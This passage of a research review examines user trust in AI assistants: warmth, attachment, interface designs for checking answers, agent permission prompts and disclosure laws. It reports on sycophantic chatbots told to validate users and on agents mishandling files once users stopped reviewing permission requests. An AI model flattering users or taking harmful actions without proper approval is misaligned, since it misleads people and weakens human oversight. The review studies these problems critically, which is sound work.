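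The results for warmth are mixed. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six difficult factual questions with a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. The warm version gave the same answers as the neutral one, but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Warmth didn't change how much they checked the answers, though they could open a web search with one click. Checking depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as their general trust in chatbots.

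These people relied too much on the chatbot, but we can't tell whether they discounted its errors, because nobody showed them that it had been wrong. Warmth may have made them more likely to accept its answer when they were unsure, which is different from continuing to trust it after a mistake.

The same three researchers then ran a larger experiment, *Personalized to Persuade*, with 407 people. Participants approved or rejected a budget that experts had recommended for a flood barrier, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. Warmth had no detectable effect on trust or on people's decisions. In every version, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget went on to reject it. On its own, warmth made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale. The budget decision had no correct answer, so this experiment doesn't test reactions to errors either.

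In both experiments, people rated even the neutral assistant above the midpoint for warmth, so the researchers compared a fairly warm assistant with a warmer one. A colder assistant might have produced a larger difference. The effect of adding emojis is also weak evidence of how a user feels about an assistant after a year of daily conversations.

### Emotional support and the loss of GPT-4o

People who turn to AI when they are upset are among the most likely to identify with it. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) followed 24 people who used assistants such as ChatGPT for emotional support at least once a week. The participants wrote 92 diary entries over two weeks, shared 75 conversations and gave interviews.

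The users' trust grew partly from familiarity, as the assistants adapted to what they had been told. It also came from having a fairly detailed idea of how AI works and knowing that they, the users, controlled the conversation. The assistants' personal, positive and persuasive language seemed to encourage trust, but also made people less likely to remember they were talking to a machine.

A user who believes she steers the conversation may blame herself for a bad answer. This is only a possibility, because the study wasn't designed to test reactions to known errors. Such a test would be difficult for this kind of use, since questions like whether to forgive a sister rarely have a correct answer. The study also left out anyone who had already given up on AI.

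A strong public display of attachment to an assistant came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some said they had lost a friend or a confidant, and others complained that the new model was cold. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

Those protests are good evidence of attachment, since people were upset at losing a particular model even though OpenAI had offered them a more capable one. But they don't show that people discounted GPT-4o's errors, because users learned nothing new about how often the model was wrong when OpenAI removed it. People can be attached to a model and still remember that it gave them bad advice.

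We also don't know how accurate the protesters thought GPT-4o was, before or after the change. Some had built working routines around it and could want those back without identifying with the model or being attached to it. To connect the protests to the hypothesis, a researcher would need to have measured the protesters' trust before and after they caught GPT-4o in a mistake, and compared the results with those of users who didn't mind the change.

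### When closeness makes an error worse

Identifying with an assistant might make users weigh its errors more heavily, contrary to the hypothesis. Lewicki thought that betrayal hurts most where trust is high, and Fulmer and Gelfand found some signs that people who identify with a group react more sharply to a large violation by one of its members. Ruth expects more of her assistant than Ines does. If Ruth concludes that it never cared about accuracy, she has to give up her whole view of the assistant, while Ines only has to adjust her estimate of its reliability.

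*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) offers some evidence on this question. Its 120 participants chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a sociable chatbot that asked about their favourite food and shared its own. Drew then made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants learned of the mistake from Drew, a web page or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

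People in every group rated Drew's likability at about 6.2 out of 7, but they rated its trustworthiness at 5.6 when it corrected itself and 4.8 when the correction came from elsewhere. In the latter groups, some people came to distrust its friendliness. One said that Drew had seemed credible "probably because he was so pleasant", and another felt that Drew was "being super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

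These few comments don't show that people who felt closer to Drew lost more trust. Sen and Lee measured both closeness and trustworthiness, but they report how closeness related to how far people gave up the false belief, not how it related to trustworthiness. When Drew corrected itself, people who had confided in it more changed their minds more (r = .38). When the correction came from the web page or Dr. Kerry, there was no clear relationship.

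So feeling close to Drew didn't make people keep believing what it had told them. If anything, they listened more carefully when it admitted a mistake. But the hypothesis is about trust in Drew's next claim, and a person can stop believing that spinach is full of iron and still trust that next claim as much as before. People also rated Drew's trustworthiness only after the correction, so we can't tell how far it had fallen.

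High expectations, like closeness, can make a failure more damaging to trust. Manor and colleagues describe a robot study by Desai and colleagues in which trust fell more when a reliable robot began to fail than when a robot had been unreliable all along. If identifying with an assistant raises a user's expectations, a sharp fall in trust after an error may come from the broken expectation rather than from a feeling of betrayal.

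#### Loyalty without identification

Perceived usefulness can explain why people stay with a flawed assistant without assuming that they share its values. Beacock and colleagues described users who kept using AI after bad failures because of what it let them do. Even in the study of emotional support, where we might expect people to talk mainly about a bond, all 24 participants gave convenience as a reason for using AI. One wrote that "it's there whenever I'm in trouble".

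If Ruth stays because the assistant is useful, her estimate of its accuracy should fall as far as Ines's does, even though she keeps using it. If she stays because she has discounted the error, her estimate should barely change. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by recording only whether people come back.

### Should trust resist some evidence?

We have so far treated a user's failure to lower their trust after an error as a mistake, unless they have enough earlier evidence to justify keeping it. Some philosophers would object that trusting someone properly involves some resistance to evidence against them, and that a person who revised her opinion of a friend with every new fact would not really be trusting that friend.

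In *Trust and Rationality* (1987), Judith Baker considers someone whose friend is accused of wrongdoing on strong evidence. A good friend believes in the accused's innocence rather than weighing the evidence as a juror would, and Baker argues that this can be rational because of the commitment that friendship involves.

Karen Jones, in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996), gives a different reason. She describes trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, together with an expectation that the person will be moved by the thought that we are counting on them. Like an emotion, this optimism affects what we notice and how we interpret it, so we look for an innocent explanation first. For Jones, whether such trust is justified depends on what is at stake, how common untrustworthy people are in the setting, and whether we know ourselves to be too trusting.

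Jones's account describes Ruth well. If she is optimistic about her assistant's goodwill, she will look for an innocent explanation of the false citation. Whether she *should* depends on whether the reasons friends have for doing this also apply to her and the assistant.

If Baker's friend is innocent, doubting her does her wrong and may end the friendship. Checking an assistant's citations doesn't obviously wrong anyone, and it doesn't end the relationship, since the assistant will answer the next question in the same way. People disagree about whether AI systems have interests that count morally, but even if they do, checking an assistant's citations seems to harm it very little.

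Commitment is harder to find in a chatbot. A friend has usually made sacrifices for us and expects to make more, which supports our faith in her. Gulati and Oliver point out that a chatbot, unlike a human salesperson, has no moral accountability. The users who wanted GPT-4o back had committed themselves to it, but OpenAI decided whether the relationship continued.

Trust can also make people more trustworthy. Someone who knows we are counting on her may try harder not to let us down, and Jones includes this expectation in her account. We have no good reason to think that an assistant cites regulations more accurately because its user has stopped checking the citations. In the model by Bashir and colleagues, developers instead had less reason to make safe AI once users stopped checking.

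Ruth's trust in the assistant could derive from trust in the people who built it, since people can have commitments. Manzini and colleagues allow for this kind of trust. They also describe a philosophical view that trust is the wrong basis for dealing with strangers or institutions whose motives we can't judge. On that view, we should depend on assurances such as laws, certification and professional standards, especially where the other party's interests may conflict with ours. This seems to describe Ruth's position better than friendship does, because she has never met the developers.

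Baker's case is also hard to apply to assistants because it concerns guilt, and most of an assistant's errors are failures of competence. Friendship may require me to believe that my friend didn't steal the money, but it doesn't require me to accept her arithmetic, and if she has got us lost twice, I can look at the map without betraying her. Even if an assistant could be a friend in the full sense, friendship would give Ruth no reason to believe in a regulation that doesn't exist.

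Only the part of the philosophers' case that rests on evidence carries over to assistants. We know our friends well, and their years of honesty make any one accusation against them less likely to be true. A user who has checked hundreds of an assistant's answers has similar evidence, at least until the assistant is next updated, and Bayes' rule already accounts for that evidence.

Someone who uses an assistant for companionship and values the conversations for their own sake may have another reason to forgive its errors. If it says something clumsy while comforting her, she loses little by overlooking it and can keep enjoying the conversation. But that doesn't give her a reason to trust what it says about her medication.

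### The study that is missing

None of these studies measured how strongly users identified with an assistant and then tracked those users' trust after they noticed an error. The robotic dog was attentive but was not shown to share anyone's values. The sycophantic models seemed to share people's views, but nobody revealed the models' mistakes. De Visser and colleagues tracked trust as errors accumulated, but they varied how humanlike the agent was.

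A proper test would start with new users and keep the assistant on the same version throughout. Researchers would show everyone the correct answers to the same set of early tasks, so that all had the same evidence about its accuracy. Every few weeks, they would measure identification, attachment and perceived usefulness separately. They would also ask users how accurate they thought the assistant was and how sure they were, perhaps with the hypothetical questions that Biswas and colleagues used.

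Then, in a week chosen at random for each person, the assistant would make a harmless error and the researchers would point it out. People still waiting for their error would serve as a comparison, which would show how trust was drifting anyway. Some errors should be plain mistakes and others should appear to favour the company, because forgiveness based on good intentions ought to survive only the first kind. The researchers would measure trust just before the error, just after it and again some weeks later, and record whether people checked or accepted the next few answers. The main explanations predict different results:

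| Explanation | Belief in the assistant's accuracy after the error | Use of the assistant after the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identification protects trust | Falls less among people who identify | Holds up among people who identify |
| Identification makes errors hurt more | Falls more among people who identify, at least after serious errors | Drops among people who identify |
| Usefulness keeps people loyal | Falls equally, however much people identify | Holds up among people who find it useful |

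The study would have to be fairly large. Among the car-sales employees, identification predicted forgiveness of a supervisor with a coefficient of .17. If identification with an assistant correlated that strongly with the fall in trust, researchers would need about 270 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. Roughly half of the IWM panel had dropped out after ten months, so a study that long might have to recruit about 540.

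Users who identify with an assistant may discount its errors for some other reason, such as being more forgiving of everyone. To address this, researchers could randomly assign users either an assistant that remembers their earlier conversations and refers back to the standards they care about, or one that starts afresh each time. If the first group came to identify with the assistant more and then lost less trust after the same error, that would be much stronger evidence that identification makes users discount errors, provided that the memory hadn't also improved the answers.

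Sen and Lee plan to follow people's trust and beliefs over time as they use a social chatbot. Their study could test the hypothesis if it measured identification as well as liking and self-disclosure before the chatbot's first mistake.

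## Which interface designs make users check when they should?

Designers can more easily change what Ruth sees next to an invented regulation than whether she believes that her assistant shares her standards. For example, they can add a confidence score, a link to the law, or a button that she can't click for ten seconds. Mehrotra and colleagues list confidence scores, explanations and warning signals among the methods researchers had tried by 2022. Newer trials have adapted these methods to language models, with mixed results.

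A design succeeds if it reduces people's reliance on wrong answers more than their reliance on right ones. Suppose an assistant gives a user 100 answers, 80 of them right, and she accepts 90% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. The table compares two ways of warning her.

| Design | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No warning | 72 | 18 |
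| Warning that lowers reliance everywhere | 56 | 14 |
| Warning that helps her spot errors | 68 | 10 |

With the first warning, she accepts 70% of answers, whether right or wrong. She avoids 4 errors but rejects 16 more correct answers, so she is worse off unless accepting a wrong answer does her more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A study that measured only overreliance would still report a success, because the share of wrong answers she accepts fell from 90% to 70%.

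### Warnings and confidence displays

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, applied this kind of test to three designs. They had 400 Americans answer two logic questions from the law school entrance exam and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it wrong, and answered again. One group saw only the advice, a second also saw a reminder to verify it, and a third saw the advice with red or pink marking the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. A fourth saw the reasoning but had to work out the conclusion themselves.

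People relied less on bad advice with these designs, but mostly because they relied less on all advice. The exception was the reminder on the logic questions, where people followed good advice more often and bad advice less often. This is surprising because the reminder was the same under every answer, so it gave no hint about which answers were wrong. It may have prompted people to read the arguments more closely, which helps with a logic question but not with estimating the number of beans in a jar. The result could also be chance, since it was the only success among three designs and two tasks.

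None of the designs significantly changed how many logic questions people got right. Across all groups, 46% of answers were right after people saw the advice. If people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the model had it, 62% would have been right.

The researchers' main measure divides how often people follow right advice by how often they follow wrong advice. This ratio can overrate a design that discourages people from following any advice. A user who accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones scores 4, while one who accepts 90% and 45% scores 2, even though the first user rejects most of the right answers.

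A confidence display should do better than a general warning because it can vary from one answer to the next. But it helps only if the assistant is less confident when it is wrong, and language models often remain confident in their mistakes. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 2026) kept this flaw in their experiment to make it realistic. Their 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from a model that was wrong on four. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw shading showing the model's uncertainty about each word, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

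None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. People who saw the shaded words agreed with the model more. Those who saw either of the other displays agreed with it no more than usual, but became less confident in their own answers. The diagram also led people to check less through web searches and links, so it seems to have replaced verification.

Shaded words are easy to misread. A word may be shaded only because the model could have written "roughly" instead of "about", even when the fact itself is not in doubt, and an invented regulation number can appear with no shading. If only a few words are shaded, users may assume that the rest is correct, which could explain why agreement rose. The three displays also calculated uncertainty in different ways, so the amount of detail may not explain the difference in results.

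The phrasing of uncertainty can matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier study in which users relied less on a model's wrong answers when those answers included "I'm not sure, but..." An impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective.

### Explanations and sources

Explanations often make wrong answers more convincing, even though they can in principle help users see where an answer goes wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied more on answers that came with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. Clickable sources led people to rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when they noticed that its explanation contradicted itself.

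A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), uses these results to distinguish features that make an answer easier to check from features that make it look more authoritative. If Ruth's assistant adds a paragraph on why the regulation covers her client's product, she has more to read but still can't check whether it is right. If it gives a link to the official text, she can follow the link and find out in seconds that the text doesn't exist. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research that similarly concluded that explanations protect people from bad suggestions only when they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting.

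However, a link only helps users who click it, and someone who already trusts the assistant may take the link itself as proof. Links also help less when the source exists but doesn't support the claim, because the user has to read and understand the source to notice the mismatch.

### Answering first and other friction

Some designs, called "cognitive forcing functions", make people think before they can accept an answer. For example, they ask for the user's own answer first, impose a delay, or ask a question about the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an early study, found that such features improved the decisions people made with an AI, but people found the system less usable. The researchers suggested using them only in the few cases where they were likely to improve the decision.

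Having users answer first gives them a rough answer to compare with the assistant's, but recent trials often require it of everyone, so they can't show how much it helps. Bo and colleagues required it because they thought that people who see the advice alongside the question engage less, which can make overreliance look artificially high. Many students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues answered first and still abandoned correct answers, so it isn't enough by itself. It also suits some work badly, since a translator who has to write her own translation before seeing the assistant's hardly needs the assistant.

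In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions as a form of friction. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up council minutes. For each task, the AI showed a plan and then a draft based on it. The researchers planted a mistake, such as a missing essential step, in three of the five plans.

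Participants first judged whether the draft was ready to use. Before judging it again, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

Asking users to identify an assumption reduced overreliance the most, and it didn't add to their mental workload. Combining it with the what-if question worked less well. Users thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a company that relied on customer preference might choose the weaker design. Reducing overreliance also isn't enough to show that a design works, because a question that makes people suspicious could lead them to reject good drafts too.

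### Approving an agent's plan and steps

Errors matter more when an AI agent acts for its user, because it may pay the wrong bill before anyone notices. An obvious safeguard is to let users edit the agent's plan and approve each action. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of control with 248 people, who each worked through six simulated tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5, a model far less capable than current ones. About a quarter could only edit the plan, a quarter could only approve or correct each action, a quarter could do both and a quarter neither.

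Neither kind of control made people better at judging what to trust. Three of the agent's six plans were perfect and three were flawed, and participants said whether they trusted each one to produce the right outcome. Someone who trusted all six original plans would have scored 50%, and the average in every group was 50% or 51%. The flawed plans looked orderly and covered most of what the task required, so people usually trusted them.

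This measure is somewhat harsh because it counted trust in any flawed plan as a mistake. The agent completed one of the tasks with a flawed plan, a credit card payment, correctly 78% of the time without help. A second measure avoids this problem because it is based on whether people trusted correct results and distrusted wrong ones. It also showed no benefit from user control, with averages of 64% to 66% in the four groups.

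The effect on the results themselves depended on the task:

| Correct results | No control | Approve steps | Edit plan | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Weekday alarm (perfect plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (perfect plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. People who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step, but few succeeded. In the alarm task, some people edited a perfect plan and made it worse. In the Japan trip task, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who approved each step had a chance to catch the mistake.

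Editing therefore helped somewhat when the plan was bad and hurt somewhat when it was good, much like the general warning in the invented example. Approving steps helped more consistently, but the overall averages did not differ significantly. People with more control also reported a heavier workload and less confidence, though lower confidence was reasonable when about half the results were wrong.

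### Help that changes with the user's trust

The designs described so far treat trusting and distrustful users alike. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) varied the help each person got according to how much they trusted the assistant at that moment.

Each participant worked through 30 problems. On each one, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence level, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. They then rated, from 0 to 10, how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task, based on everything they had seen so far. In the adaptive versions, that rating determined what the AI showed them on the next problem.

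Some participants were laypeople answering school science questions, and others were doctors choosing between four diagnoses. The AI was right 71% of the time. Some of the laypeople used an overconfident version that was right 64% of the time.

The researchers first confirmed that trust ratings predicted what people would do next. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers then tested four changes:

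| Trust rating | What changed | Result at that level of trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 5 | The AI gave three or four sentences supporting its answer | Underreliance fell by 13–31%, accuracy rose by 10–19% |
| Below 5 | A message said for ten seconds that the AI was thinking | No clear benefit |
| Above 8 | The AI gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong | Overreliance fell by 10–23%, accuracy rose by 8–20% |
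| Above 8 | The user had to wait ten seconds before deciding | Less inappropriate reliance, higher accuracy |

Supporting explanations lowered the combined rate of overreliance and underreliance by 9–38%, and reasons for doubt lowered it by 19–36%. So reducing one kind of mistake did not simply cause more of the other. Using both kinds of explanation in the same session, each at its own level of trust, gave the best results.

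The same explanations helped less when people saw them on every problem. Always showing doctors supporting explanations made them less accurate. With the overconfident AI, always showing reasons for doubt made trusting users do worse than showing no explanations. The researchers suspect that people lose faith in explanations after seeing many misleading ones, or stop reading them closely.

#### The test with a language model

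The researchers then replaced the simulated AI with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model. It worked through each science question ten times, gave its most common answer, and used that answer's share of the ten attempts as its confidence. When a user's trust was low, the model also showed the reasoning from an attempt that reached that answer. When trust was high, it showed the reasoning from one that reached the other answer, if any had. Thirty people used this version, and thirty used the model without the added reasoning.

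| When the user's trust was | Measure | No changes | Adapted to trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low or high | Accuracy of final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Low or high | Overreliance plus underreliance | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Low | Underreliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| High | Overreliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |

The model could give counterarguments to its own answer only when its ten attempts disagreed, which is also when the answer was more likely to be wrong. This probably made the counterarguments more useful than if they had appeared every time. Even so, when trusting users initially disagreed with a wrong answer, they switched to it 42% of the time.

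Some of the benefit may not come from adapting to trust. People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, and the wait may also have helped. The tables cover only moments of low or high trust, and because the explanations could change people's later ratings, the groups may have reached those moments for different reasons.

An everyday assistant would also need a measure of how much its user trusts it. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of a session, and the best estimates correlated only .51 with participants' own ratings. Asking users to rate their trust after every answer would be tiresome. The participants also learned the correct answer each time, which users outside the laboratory rarely do.

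A user who rates their trust in an assistant at 9 out of 10 may not need slowing down if the assistant is much better than they are at the task. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with the assistant's actual reliability. They also warn that companies could use estimates of trust to manipulate people. For instance, a company might reassure doubtful users but never slow down trusting ones.

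### Coaching users or deciding for them

Users need some ability to check an assistant's answers themselves, and relying on the assistant could weaken that ability. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people who judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each of three sessions over four weeks, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

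The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. But accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because people missed more fakes.

This fall is measured from the unaided test at the end of the first session, although MIT News, in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, describes it as a fall from before the study started. At the start of each session, before people had used the chatbot that day, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance. People therefore seem to have recovered between sessions, and tiredness may explain part of the later drop. The study had no group that worked without a chatbot, so it can't show that the chatbot caused the decline.

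Danry told MIT News that AIs that "tell" are more likely to make people rely on them, while those that "ask" are better at helping people learn to judge for themselves. The evidence comes from comparing conversations in which the chatbot used different strategies. When it asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse at spotting fakes during the conversation (r = −.18, not significant) but better on their own afterwards (r = .29). When it gave away the answer at the start, people tended to be less accurate before using it (r = −.31).

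But everyone used the same persuasive chatbot, which happened to ask more questions in some conversations than in others, so the researchers did not compare a coaching chatbot with one that replaces the user's judgement. Guiding questions were most strongly linked to people's accuracy *before* they used the chatbot in each session (r = .46). Rani and colleagues think this may reflect learning, but the chatbot may also have asked more questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes.

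The analysis also covered up to 21 strategies, so a single weak correlation (r = .29, p = .047) could easily be due to chance. One type of question, asking people how confident they were, was even associated with worse performance when they later worked alone (r = −.42). A proper test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks, a chatbot that tells, or no chatbot.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports harm after only brief use of an AI. Because that AI gave complete answers on demand, the paper doesn't show whether coaching would have avoided the harm.

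### Do the effects last?

A pause or a question may work partly because it is new. Most of these trials ended before people could get used to the design, and few looked separately at people who already trusted the assistant:

| Design | How long each person used it | Tested on people who already trusted the assistant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reminder, highlighted words, missing conclusion | Four questions, about ten minutes | No |
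| Uncertainty displays | Eight questions | No |
| Questions about a plan | Five tasks, about an hour | No |
| Editing plans and approving steps | Six tasks, roughly half an hour | No |
| Help adapted to trust | 30 problems | Yes, but the trust was minutes old |
| News chatbot | Three sessions over four weeks | No |

A doctor who trusts an AI after a run of correct diagnoses has seen evidence that it is accurate, whereas Ruth trusts her assistant because she thinks it cares about accuracy. If it listed reasons why a citation might be wrong, she might take its modesty as further proof that it cares, and trust it more.

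The best evidence of how people treat a safeguard once they're used to it comes from the permission requests that agents show before running a command or opening a file. Of 16 agent users questioned for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 read these requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. These reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often approval fails.

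*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that people who approve everything may be tired or in a hurry. Agents that learn from past approvals when to stop asking could therefore mistake fatigue for trust. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial agents, found that the only alternative to asking the user was often to let another language model approve the actions, with little or no control for the user.

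Asking users about fewer actions could make each request more useful. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, two of them harmful, and asks about every one. A user who reads a random 10% of the requests reads 20 and sees 0.2 harmful actions on average. If the agent asks only about the 20 riskiest actions, including both harmful ones, and she reads a random half of the requests, she reads 10 and sees one harmful action on average.

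Asking users to check only risky actions depends on the agent recognising which ones are risky, since any it missed would go ahead unchecked. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this screening by risk as the only method that promises both security and less fatigue, but found no commercial agent that used it.

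## What should an assistant disclose about its errors and limits?

A company can also tell users more about the assistant itself. Unlike a confidence score on a single answer, this kind of disclosure applies to many answers at once. Ruth, who believes that her assistant cares about accuracy as she does, might learn any of five things:

| What she learns | Belief it should change |
| --- | --- |
| She is talking to an AI | That somebody with feelings and commitments is replying |
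| It gets 70% of legal citations right | How often this kind of answer is correct |
| The regulation it cited yesterday doesn't exist | That the answer was right and, to a lesser extent, that similar answers are |
| The model changed on Monday | That her past experience of it still applies |
| The company earns more the longer she stays | That its friendliness is purely for her benefit |

### Reminders that a chatbot isn't human

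Lawmakers have concentrated on telling people that they are talking to an AI. The EU's AI Act requires it, and so do the laws on companion chatbots that twelve American states had passed by September 2026, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). Three of the state laws, in New York, California and Hawaii, are already in force, and the other nine start in 2027. The states differ on when the notice must appear:

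| State | When the company must say that the chatbot isn't human | In force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York | At the start (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours | Yes |
| California | If a reasonable person could mistake it for a human | Yes |
| Washington | At the start, then every three hours, or every hour for minors | From 2027 |

The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) contains the statute that sets New York's intervals. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) describes California's test. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes Washington's rules, which also require companies to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human when a user asks.

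The rules for children are getting stricter. From 1 January 2027, a New York law signed in October 2026 bars companies from offering minors chatbots that pretend to be human, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California will replace its existing rules for minors, which include a reminder every three hours to take a break. Most of the new duties start in July 2027, according to Eichen and Leong in *Adam's Law* (2026). They also think California's definition of a companion chatbot probably covers some general-purpose assistants, because it includes any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations.

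Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, said that people who know they are talking to an AI still start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment (BTPM, *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers*, 2025). His quoted explanation doesn't mention accuracy. A reminder could therefore interrupt a user's attachment without making them less sure that the chatbot's medical advice is right.

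The best test of such a notice is in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. Some people saw no label, and others saw a banner throughout the conversation that read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The banner had no detectable effect on how competent or moral people thought the chatbot was. It also didn't make them feel less understood or cared for.

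The participants probably already knew they were talking to an AI, so the banner gave them no new information. It also stayed on the screen for one short conversation, whereas New York and Washington require a notice that reappears after hours of use. The result is therefore weak evidence about attachment. It is better evidence about accuracy. That finding is unsurprising, since knowing that something is a machine doesn't reveal how often it is right.

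A reminder within the conversation may work differently. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people rating conversations with companion chatbots liked a chatbot less and trusted its reliability less when it described itself as an AI or added a disclaimer. But ratings also fell when a chatbot invalidated what the user had said, so people may have been reacting to an unwelcome remark rather than judging the chatbot's accuracy.

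Reminders could also deepen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to an opinion paper by the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and a colleague, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. The two also doubt that reminders help people much if they knowingly sought out a chatbot. In Shibuya's Japanese survey, people who felt relieved that they weren't talking to a human confided in AI more often than others. A reminder might confirm what these people already liked about AI.

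### How accurate is it on this kind of task?

A more familiar disclosure is the standing line, like the one OpenAI has put on ChatGPT, that an assistant can make mistakes. It might correct a new user who thinks that computers don't make mistakes. After that it has little to offer, because it accompanies right and wrong answers alike. By Bayes' rule,

odds that an answer is right, given the warning = odds beforehand × P(warning | right) / P(warning | wrong).

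A disclaimer that appears with every answer, right or wrong, doesn't change the odds that a particular answer is correct. It can still prompt a user to check an answer, but probably less often once she has seen it many times.

In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a disclaimer similar to OpenAI's on 508 people, using a chatbot that gave information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Telling people that the chatbot's training data were uncertain did not significantly change how trustworthy they found it or how credible they found its information.

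More specific information can help. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people to make 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, people could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and then learned whether the answer was right. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten were poor, depending on the group. A new set of ten appeared after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and keep using it.

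Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others had partial information, which was an accuracy score of about 90% or 65% for each system. All the good systems had the high score, but so did a third of the poor ones, much as a real product can do well on a public test and badly in use. Another group, which faced nine poor systems, had full information, which was the score plus a rating of the system's training data. This was enough to identify every poor system.

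We can work out from this design how much the score was worth:

| Poor systems out of ten | Chance of a right answer from a random system | Chance from a system with a high score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

People usually get 50–60% of such questions right by themselves. When six systems were poor, delegating was therefore better than answering alone only if people used the score. When nine were poor, three of the four systems with a high score were poor, so people were better off ignoring all the systems.

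People who saw the accuracy score chose better systems, but they didn't delegate significantly more or less often. Compared with people who saw only names, they got about 1.2 more answers right out of every ten when three systems were poor, and 0.8 more when six were. When nine were poor, there was no reliable gain.

People given full information got about three more answers right out of ten than people who saw only names. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time. Delegating so little cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five right answers out of 30. The researchers suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the systems.

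People who saw only names got feedback after every decision but learned little from it. They still overestimated the number of poor systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Feedback alone may be a slow way to learn how good AI products are in general, even if it helps users judge a single assistant.

#### What an average leaves out

Accuracy figures could help users decide which tasks to give an assistant, but they need a separate figure for each kind of task. Suppose an assistant gets 95% of 800 routine translations right and 70% of 200 legal citations. That makes 760 + 140 = 900 right answers out of 1,000, so the company can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. A user who applies that figure to the citations will expect 20 errors and get 60. People already carry beliefs about an assistant from one task to the next, and a single figure gives them another reason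 to do so.

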